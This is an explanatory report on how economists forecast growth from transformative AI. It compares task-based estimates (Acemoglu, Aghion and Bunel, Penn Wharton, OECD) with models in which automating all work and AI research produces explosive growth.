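# Would regulation and other bottlenecks limit economic growth from transformative AI? How the share of tasks automated shapes the forecasts

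## How a share of automated tasks becomes a growth forecast

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence able to do most or all economically valuable work, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts of economic growth with advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists estimates in the middle of the range, including two from 2023: 1.5 extra percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The highest numbers come from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Dario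 Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent and beyond. They also quote Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100 percent a year.

Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what share of the economy's tasks AI takes over and how far the remaining tasks, slow adoption and regulation limit growth. Optimism about the technology explains less of it. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

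### Output, productivity and tasks

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery that buys a second oven bakes more bread, but its TFP rises only if it bakes more bread with the same bakers and ovens. The labour share is the part of total income that workers receive as pay; the rest goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the US labour share at 60 percent before AI.

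To estimate AI's effect on GDP, most economists break the economy into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, that a person or a machine can do. Economists usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database with 18,796 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Korinek and colleagues also distinguish a task from its instances, each of which is a single contract review in this example. They point out that AI is introduced instance by instance, so a model may review some contracts while a lawyer reads others unaided. What AI can do and what people use it for (adoption) can therefore differ widely even within one task.

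### What "the share automated" can mean

A claim that AI will automate 30 percent of tasks may refer to any of four quantities, which can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The broadest measure is the share of exposed tasks, meaning tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them. On a scale that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. The average score in computer and mathematical jobs is 94 percent.

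Far fewer tasks may be profitable to automate. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, observe that good accuracy is fairly cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. A firm stops paying for accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves, and leaves the rest of the task to a person. The paper covers 420 tasks that computer vision could take on. For a single firm acting alone, automation is profitable for work that accounts for only about 11 percent of the wages spent on those tasks, and most of that is partial automation. The figure covers one kind of AI and rises sharply if one supplier can spread its development costs over every firm with the same task, so applying it to the whole economy would be a mistake.

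Another measure is the share of tasks for which people do use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, compared the exposure scores with workplace use of Claude, the company's model. In computer and mathematical jobs, exposure was 94 percent, but coverage was 33 percent. They never saw Claude perform some exposed tasks, such as authorising drug refills for pharmacies. People also use other AI assistants at work, so true coverage is probably higher.

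The narrowest measure is the share of tasks that AI does without a person. In a sample of conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) classed 45 percent as automation, where the user hands over the task, and 52 percent as augmentation, where the user and model work on it together. These are shares of conversations with one chatbot, not of the economy's work. Massenkoff and McCrory count assisted use at half weight, so their 33 percent figure combines assisted use with automation.

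Radiology shows how far apart these numbers can lie in one occupation. Reading scans is about as exposed as work gets: by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, Knowable Magazine reports. But reading scans is only part of the job. Deena Mousa, in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. (A reader objected that the study's hours include meals, teaching and surgical-style procedures, and that someone who mainly reads scans would have a higher share.)

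Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists use AI. The Royal College of Radiologists reports in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains* (2026) that 75 percent of British radiology departments use AI, but only 11 percent use it to draft reports, and that overall workload has not fallen so far. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed, so letting the software read scans alone is rarely worthwhile. Healthcare in Europe counts only two products in clinical use that make decisions without human oversight. One of them, LumineticsCore, screens photographs of the eye. A forecaster could therefore cite real figures to treat radiology as a third automated, half automated or barely automated.

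### Counting tasks and weighting them by cost

The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. Data entry workers have nine tasks in O*NET, and Anthropic found Claude in use for two of them, or 22 percent by count. One of the two, reading source documents and entering their contents, fills most of the working day, so the occupation ranks among the most affected once the researchers weight tasks by time and by Claude's success rate. Microbiologists are the opposite case, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes up most of their hours.

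A growth forecast should weight each task by its cost share, the part of total spending that goes to it. Halving the cost of a task that takes up 2 percent of spending saves the economy 1 percent of its spending, however many entries the task has in a list of tasks. Hours worked are a fair substitute for cost share within one job, but they are misleading across jobs because an hour of a surgeon's time costs more than an hour of a clerk's.

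With cost weights in hand, a first estimate is one line of multiplication. Korinek and colleagues give this example for the start of 2030, using the values of their middle scenario. AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, weighted by pay. Firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of that work. Where they use it, cost falls by 0.45 in logarithms, which is about 36 percent. Pay makes up 60 percent of spending, so:

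0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032

AI has then raised TFP by about 3 percent since 2024, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Someone who mistook the 30 percent for the share of work that AI already performs would leave out the 0.40 and get 8 percent. The formula has no term for whether AI replaces or assists workers, because a given cost saving raises TFP equally either way. Replacement affects how the gain is divided between wages and the owners of capital.

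### How easily one task makes up for another

This multiplication works for small changes, but for large ones the result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

For example, a law firm might have two tasks, drafting contracts and checking them, that each account for half its costs. AI multiplies the amount of drafting, while the amount of checking stays the same. The table shows the firm's total output as a multiple of its starting level, using the standard formula, which Korinek and colleagues also use.

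| Drafting rises | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | just under 2 |

With σ above 1, the firm can substitute extra drafting for scarce checking, and output grows without limit as drafting improves. At exactly 1 there is still no ceiling, but each tenfold improvement in drafting multiplies output by only 3.2. Below 1, both tasks are essential and output has a ceiling, even with infinitely many drafts. The ceiling is 16 times the starting output at σ = 0.8 and only double at σ = 0.5. Checking is then a weak link, an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output however good the other tasks become. At σ = 0.5, moving all the drafters to checking would raise the ceiling from two to four times the starting output, but would not remove it.

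The tenfold rise also changes how the firm's spending is divided. At σ = 0.5, drafting falls from 50 percent of the firm's costs to 9 percent, while at σ = 2 it rises to 76 percent. The share stays constant only at σ = 1, so cost shares measured today go out of date as automation proceeds. When σ is below 1, a growing share of costs goes to the tasks that machines have not yet improved.

Nobody knows σ with much confidence. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 and report that published estimates range from below one to above one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an even lower value. The full range of the table falls within that uncertainty.

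### Levels and growth rates

Suppose the law firm's output doubles. Output grows by 4.7 percent a year if the doubling takes 15 years, and by almost 15 percent a year if it takes five. Growth then stops, and the firm ends up equally productive either way. Economists call this a level effect, a one-time rise in output that lifts the growth rate only while it is happening. Growth stays high only if something keeps raising output, such as a steady supply of newly automated tasks or new ideas.

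Because growth compounds, annual rates that look small imply very large gains over time. Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate. Becoming twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as at the start. Explosive growth, which economists usually put at 30 percent a year or more, would make it about 50 times as rich in the first 15 years.

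The baseline for all such figures is US growth per person, which has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). That rate doubles incomes every 35 years and raises them by about 35 percent in 15. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time without raising the rate. One possible reading, which Jones calls pessimistic, is that those inventions kept growth from slowing and that AI will merely do the same.

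It helps to check whether a forecast refers to income per person or to the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues also assume 2 percent growth without AI, but they mean growth in total GDP, and a larger workforce accounts for a third of a percentage point of it.

### Bottlenecks that delay and bottlenecks that cap

A bottleneck is anything that limits growth when other inputs are plentiful. It can be a task, a rule, or a shortage of capital, materials or demand. People arguing about AI and growth often confuse bottlenecks that delay a gain with those that limit its size.

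Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines learn to check the law firm's contracts twenty years after they learn to draft them. Output doubles, stalls, and then grows rapidly once machines can check, so the bottleneck delays the gain. If clients always insist on a human checker, output still doubles and stalls, but after that it grows only as fast as human checkers improve, so the bottleneck caps the gain. The firm's output is the same in both cases for the first twenty years, so a decade of slow growth would be weak evidence about the long run.

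Jones leans toward the view that bottlenecks would delay explosive growth. He sums up the model he built with Tonetti by saying that growth "could indeed explode — but slowly!" They run the model both with automation that eventually reaches every task and with automation that remains incomplete. Moll and Imas are also sceptical only about timing, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

Rules are harder to classify. A requirement that a physician sign every scan is at first a friction, meaning a cost or delay between AI being able to do a task and being used for it. The requirement delays the gain by ten years if legislators drop it after ten years, but acts as a cap if they never do, and the technology doesn't determine which will happen.

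## The case that AI will add little to growth this decade

The lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth come from multiplying four fractions, each of which looks reasonable on its own. They do not depend on regulation, or on tasks that machines can never learn. The best-known calculation is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), first circulated in 2024. Several later estimates reuse its framework with different numbers, so it is fairly easy to see where they differ.

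### Hulten's theorem

The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, under which making a task slightly cheaper raises TFP by the task's cost share times the percentage saving. A firm that already spends its money well gains almost nothing extra by rearranging its work around a slightly cheaper task, so the money saved is nearly the whole gain.

In the law firm example, drafting and checking each account for half of costs. If AI makes drafting 10 percent cheaper, the theorem gives a saving of 0.5 × 10 = 5 percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, hardly changes this result. An exact calculation that lets the firm move staff between the two tasks gives a saving of 5.1 percent when σ is 0.5 and 5.3 percent when σ is 2.

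The value of σ matters a great deal once the saving is large. If drafting becomes 90 percent cheaper, the theorem gives a saving of 45 percent, so each dollar buys 1.8 times as much legal work. The exact answer is 2.3 times if σ is 0.5 and 5.5 times if σ is 2. Acemoglu can therefore avoid choosing a value for σ only as long as AI's effects are small.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu estimates that tasks exposed to AI account for 20 percent of GDP, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. He assumes that firms will find AI profitable for 23 percent of that work within ten years, a figure from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of tasks that computer vision could do. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

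Where firms do use AI, he assumes that it saves 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average of two studies, one of customer service agents (14 percent) and one of people doing professional writing (40 percent). Pay makes up only 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed work, and the formula counts no saving on the rest, such as computers and offices. So:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

TFP ends up 0.66 percent higher after ten years, which is about 0.07 percentage points a year. (The 0.71 percent that AI Frontiers reports is what the same multiplication gives with a labour share of 57 percent.)

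Acemoglu thinks even this is too generous. Most studies of AI at work test easy tasks, where the context is clear and a good answer is simple to recognise. Much of the economy's work is harder, so he expects smaller savings there. His preferred estimate is that total factor productivity (TFP) will rise by about 0.55 percent over the decade, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, with GDP up by 1 to 1.5 percent. GDP rises more than TFP because firms buy more equipment when it becomes more productive.

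### The same formula with Aghion and Bunel's inputs

The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence through the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, get:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, a research centre at Acemoglu's university, compares the two papers' inputs. The table below adds a last column showing how Acemoglu's 0.66 percent changes when one input at a time is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's value.

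| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Part of it profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |

The exposed share affects Aghion and Bunel's estimate most, and their evidence for it is the weakest. They take their figure of 60 percent from a study that rates jobs by the human abilities required, but they also cite two studies that rate individual tasks and found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. The 60 percent is also a share of tasks, not of GDP, which Aghion and Bunel acknowledge, and they assume that the two shares are similar.

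Their argument about profitability is stronger. Keeping the profitable share at 23 percent for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. In Svanberg and colleagues' projections, the share reaches about 50 percent in ten years if costs fall by roughly 22 percent a year, which is Aghion and Bunel's figure for the recent decline in computing costs. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar to automate today would cost about eight cents after ten years. If costs halve every year, the share reaches about 80 percent. The 23 percent starting point could still be too high, since Li and colleagues later put the figure at 11 percent for a firm acting alone.

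The estimates of labour savings differ mainly because of one experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster. Acemoglu leaves it out because the test task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel include it, and they also put the gain from the customer service tool at 25 percent instead of 14 because the agents improved over their first months with it. Aghion and Bunel meant to keep Acemoglu's value for the labour share, so the difference there is not a real disagreement.

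Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, using the lowest and highest values they consider defensible for each input. They also try a method that needs no task data and instead compares AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 points a year, and if it matches the American computer boom around 2000, it adds 0.8. These figures give a sense of scale, but the method assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is the point in dispute.

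### The Penn Wharton and OECD estimates in the same units

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives another reason to doubt Acemoglu's exposed share. It uses the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues but finds a share of 40 percent, twice Acemoglu's.

The difference comes from how the two economists read one category. Besides their exposure scale, Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks by how much of the work AI could do: none, up to 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, they also scored these categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu wanted to count tasks where AI could do more than half the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the middle category's score of 0.5 to mean exactly half and left that category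 out, so his 20 percent covers only tasks where AI could do at least 90 percent of the work. Arnon follows the original definitions and includes the category, which seems the better reading. Using the scores as weights gives a total close to Arnon's, 38 percent. Including the middle category would double Acemoglu's result to 1.3 percent over ten years.

Otherwise, Arnon stays close to Acemoglu. He keeps the 23 percent figure, so that AI affects just under 10 percent of today's GDP, and he assumes labour savings of 25 percent, rising to 40 percent over the coming decades. He adds a timetable based on how personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing spread through workplaces. AI's contribution to annual TFP growth starts at 0.01 points in 2025, reaches 0.09 in 2027, peaks at about 0.2 in the early 2030s and then fades. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher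 by 2075. This is almost entirely a level effect, since the growth rate rises permanently by less than 0.04 points. That small permanent increase occurs because AI enlarges the sectors whose productivity was already growing fastest.

In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) build their estimates sector by sector. They project that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. They include the savings to firms that buy services such as software or legal advice when AI makes those services cheaper, which the simple multiplication omits. They also subtract something because spending tends to shift towards sectors that AI improves less.

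*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), the OECD group's next paper, replaces the profitable share with a forecast of adoption. The group projects that between 30 and 60 percent of American firms will use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity did or as fast as mobile phones. They assume that AI raises productivity in each exposed task by 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's 27. They count the whole 30 percent towards TFP, on the grounds that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the desk and the computer. Acemoglu counts only the labour part, which leaves him with 14 percent. This accounting choice alone roughly doubles the result.

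The 2025 paper estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, in the United States and Britain. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the office-based services where AI helps most. Labour productivity rises faster than TFP because workers also get more equipment. In the group's 2024 results it rises about one and a half times as fast, so dividing the 2025 range for the United States by 1.5 gives 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP growth.

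The table puts the estimates on one basis: US TFP growth, in percentage points a year, averaged over about ten years.

| Estimate | Exposed share | Part of it where firms use AI | Saving there | Added TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour costs | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25% of labour costs, rising later | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | 10% to 80%, by sector | 30% to 60% | 30% of all costs | 0.3 to 0.9 |
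| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour costs | 0.68 |

The Penn Wharton and OECD forecasts disagree less than a recent comparison suggests. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, contrast Penn Wharton's "less than 0.04 percentage points" with the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 and call the gap wide. But the Penn Wharton figure is for total factor productivity (TFP) in the distant future, after adoption is complete, while the OECD figure is for labour productivity over the next ten years. When both forecasts use the same measure and period, the OECD range is two to six times Arnon's Penn Wharton estimate, instead of ten to thirty times.

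The highest forecasts would still be good news, since the OECD's fastest scenario is in the range of the 1990s boom, when information technology added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. But none of the forecasts made with this method is a break from the growth of the past 150 years.

### What the formula leaves out

The estimates are low partly because of the method. Even if every task were exposed, firms automated all of them, and AI saved the entire cost of labour, a labour share of 57 percent would limit the TFP gain to 57 percent over ten years, or about 4.6 percent a year. The formula cannot produce explosive growth whatever the inputs, so the low estimates are not evidence against it.

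The theorem's restriction to small changes matters less than one might expect, at least this decade. In the most extreme of the 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, listed on the MIT Stone Center page, simple multiplication gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent and their full model gives 13.4 percent. That difference of one percentage point is trivial compared with a tenfold disagreement about inputs.

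Treating AI as a single improvement of fixed ability is a more serious problem. The formula can account for progress only through its inputs, and Acemoglu's inputs describe 2023 language models and computer vision costs from about the same time. Aghion and Bunel let costs fall but keep the list of exposed tasks fixed. If AI learns to do tasks it could not do in 2023, the exposed share grows every year, and a calculation with a constant share misses that growth.

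The formula also covers only the cheaper production of things the economy already makes. Arnon notes that his version omits changes in product quality, new products, new kinds of work, and any effect on innovation. Research matters most here, because a faster flow of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their 0.68 and say the figure may therefore be a lower bound. They are cautious about the size of the effect, though, because people still have to make and test the millions of possible new materials that AI has proposed.

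A critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the channels through which most of that effect would come. This seems a fair criticism of the paper's scope, but it does not show that the missing channels will have much effect by 2034. Acemoglu does not dismiss those channels. He told Lichtenberg that the best route to large gains is AI that lets people do things they could not do before, but he doesn't think the industry is building much of it.

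### Whether newer AI changes the answer

Defenders of the low estimates can point to the productivity statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. It attributes the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and notes that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. A small effect so far is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with forecasts several times higher. In Arnon's projection, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point in 2027, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity data. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace the central drive shaft that powered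 all their machines.

The age of the inputs is harder to defend. The writing experiment behind Acemoglu's 27 percent used ChatGPT-3.5, and the exposure ratings date from 2023. But in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected firms to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. In April he had told a conference in Toronto that widespread automation would not come in the next few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

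Others have raised their estimates. The OECD group's latest paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries and allows for up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, compared with 0.6 in the main scenarios of 2024. Anthropic replaced the old experiments with data on how people use its model Claude, and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points of extra productivity growth a year. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) reports this estimate and compares it with Acemoglu's. Usage data are more current, but they cover only tasks that people chose to bring to the model, presumably because they expected it to help. Savings on those tasks may be a poor guide to savings on other tasks.

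Two of Acemoglu's inputs look too low even without any newer data. Arnon's reading of the exposure ratings raises the exposed share to 40 percent, and falling costs could plausibly raise the profitable share to 50 percent. With Acemoglu's other two numbers unchanged:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.029

This is 2.9 percent over ten years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. It is more than four times Acemoglu's figure but still a modest addition to 2 percent growth. For automation alone to add much more, AI would have to cut costs deeply across most of the economy's work, including the hard tasks where Acemoglu expects it to disappoint. He accepts this, and told Lichtenberg that for huge gains "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubts is near.

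## The case that automating all work would bring explosive growth

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines can do every task people now do for pay, including research and manual work, at a price firms will accept. Acemoglu doubts that this kind of AI is near. The rest of the argument is ordinary growth theory, under which the main reason growth is slow today disappears if factories can build machines that do the work of people.

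*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives an early full statement of the case and reviews the arguments on both sides. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They measure the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth against the highest world output of any earlier year, so recovery from a crash alone does not count.

### Why capital alone cannot sustain growth today

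The argument begins with a model that the American economist Robert Solow published in 1956. A country saves a fixed share of its output and turns the savings into capital, such as machines and buildings. Output Y depends on labour L, capital K and productivity A:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu fit the formula to the United States in 2019, when 180 million workers and about $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion of output. If the country saves 20 percent of that output, it invests $4 trillion a year. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, replacing it costs $3.5 trillion, so the capital stock barely grows.

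Suppose the country had twice as much capital and the same number of workers. Output would be only 23 percent higher, since 2^0.3 is 1.23, and investment would rise to $4.9 trillion. But replacing worn-out capital would cost $7 trillion, so the capital stock would shrink. Capital has diminishing returns because a worker with two computers does not do twice as much work as a worker with one. In Solow's model, output per person can therefore keep growing only if productivity does.

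### When factories can build labour

Now let a machine do everything a worker does. L is no longer fixed by the size of the population, because a firm can buy more of it. If investors double the number of machine workers along with all other capital, output doubles too. Writing Z for the value of all capital, machine workers included:

Y = B × Z

Economists call this an AK model, after the usual letters for the constant and for capital. The growth rate follows directly:

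growth = saving rate × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Nothing on the right-hand side falls as capital accumulates, so growth doesn't fade.

How fast the economy grows depends on what a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000, from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and from the price of AI chips in 2023. In their model, growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into machine workers and 30 percent into other capital. Each dollar of capital then yields about $1.51 of output a year, against $0.29 in the 2019 economy. At a saving rate of 20 percent, and leaving depreciation aside:

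0.20 × 1.51 ≈ 0.30

The economy grows by 30 percent a year, with no new technology and no fall in chip prices.

Growth is this fast mostly because the machines are cheap. If output per dollar of capital had stayed at $0.29, the same formula would give growth of less than 6 percent before depreciation. An American worker's labour, counted as 70 percent of output per worker, was worth about $78,000 in 2019, so a $15,000 machine that did the same job would pay for itself in about ten weeks. The table shows how growth changes with the cost of the machine.

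| Cost of one machine worker | What would explain it | Growth a year at 20% saving, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Chips become ten times cheaper | 150% |
| $15,000 | The main estimate | 30% |
| $115,000 | Each worker also needs a $100,000 industrial robot | 7% |
| $150,000 | The brain does ten times as much computing | 6% |

Depreciation matters more than the example suggests, because AI chips become obsolete within a few years. If all capital lost 30 percent of its value annually, growth in the $15,000 case would fall to about zero. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that a country would then have to save 40 percent of its income, as some East Asian countries have done, to reach 30 percent growth. Cheaper chips would help far more. The price of chips for a given amount of computing has halved about every two and a half years, which amounts to a tenfold fall in a little over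 eight years. The result therefore depends on costs that nobody knows yet, although the main trend in those costs favours explosive growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar growth rate without using a saving rate or a cost per worker. They argue that people can increase the amount of computing power per person, unlike the number of brains per person. Once machines do all essential work, output growth could rise towards the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. They assume that energy and other equipment keep up. In a later paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) add that computers and robots would become the slowest-growing essential input, and that nearly all income would eventually go to their owners.

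The economist Robin Hanson had made much the same argument in 2001. In his model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which was then about 40 percent a year. These models give similar results largely because they all replace human labor, which nobody can multiply, with machines that factories can mass-produce. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that real machines would substitute for people so completely.

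### How automated research makes growth accelerate

An AK economy grows fast but at a constant rate. Its growth speeds up only if productivity also rises, and research can raise productivity by producing new ideas. Unlike a new machine, a new idea can be used by everyone at once. For example, a better chip design improves every chip built afterwards.

In the model that Erdil and Besiroglu use for this step, productivity grows faster when society puts more into research and slower as the easy discoveries run out. If research input doubles permanently, productivity eventually rises by a factor of 2^r, where r reflects the balance between these two effects. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy in 2020, which means that permanently doubling research input would eventually raise productivity by about 25 percent.

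A second number, d, measures what happens when the economy doubles every input it can build: output rises by a factor of 2^d. Growth accelerates without limit if

r + d > 1

Today the economy can build capital but not workers, so d is about 0.3 and the sum is 0.62, which is too low for growth to take off. If machines can do all the work, d is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling the machines then doubles output and the research budget, the extra research makes every machine more productive, and the next doubling takes less time. In the model, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. The equation describes growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

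Supporters see the same loop in history. For most of the past, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so labour grew with output and world growth accelerated over the millennia. The acceleration ended when people in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people. Erdil and Besiroglu use this account to explain why American growth stayed at about 2 percent despite electricity and computers, neither of which let investment multiply labour. They concede that data on the distant past are poor, and that institutions may have mattered more than population.

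Diminishing returns to research raise the amount of automation needed for growth to accelerate. If σ is 1, no task is a hard bottleneck. In that case, with r at 0.32, machines would have to take over about 54 percent of the work people do, weighted by pay, before growth accelerated without limit. If r were half as large, the threshold would be 77 percent. If research yielded nothing, even full automation would not make growth accelerate, but the economy would still grow at the constant AK rate.

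### The 13 percent threshold

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of the condition. It separates research on AI software, research on computing hardware and research in the rest of the economy, because progress in one speeds up the others. Better software gives AI researchers more ability per chip, which they can use to design better chips. Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and research.

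Growth accelerates without limit if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language column on the paper, Davidson and colleagues explain that this requires each dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. If each dollar returns 50 cents and people reinvest it, the 50 cents returns 25, and so on, so the original dollar leads to two dollars of spending in total. If each dollar returns 90 cents, the total is ten dollars. If it returns a dollar or more, the total never stops growing. Diminishing returns to research reduce the return in each round, while automating more tasks increases it.

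This arithmetic is also why the effects climb so steeply. In the column's calibration, automating 8 percent of workers' tasks in every sector doubles long-run growth, and automating 13 percent makes growth accelerate without limit. (The model gives each task the same share of labour costs, so counting tasks and weighting them by cost give the same percentage.) The 13 percent threshold is far below 54 percent mainly because hardware research has met much milder diminishing returns than other research, so automating a task there counts for several times as much as automating one in ordinary production. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and a singularity arrives within six years.

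Davidson and colleagues call growth "explosive" if it accelerates without limit, however slow it is at first. Just above the 13 percent threshold, the takeoff could last many decades, so an economy in which AI did an eighth of the work would not suddenly grow by 30 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that σ is 1. If tasks are harder to substitute, each extra AI worker adds less than the last while people still do part of the work, and growth keeps accelerating only if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, so the 13 percent is best taken as an estimate of what the loops could do without bottlenecks.

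### How strong the research loop is

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has estimated the odds for each part of the loop separately. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone would be enough to keep progress accelerating at about 50 percent. The figure is about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for building more chips. These estimates are not independent of the 2026 paper, because the piece draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors on that paper.

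The software loop has the lowest odds but would be the fastest, because it needs no new factories. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If that remains true once AI does the research, the first systems able to automate AI development could produce far better ones within months, on the same chips.

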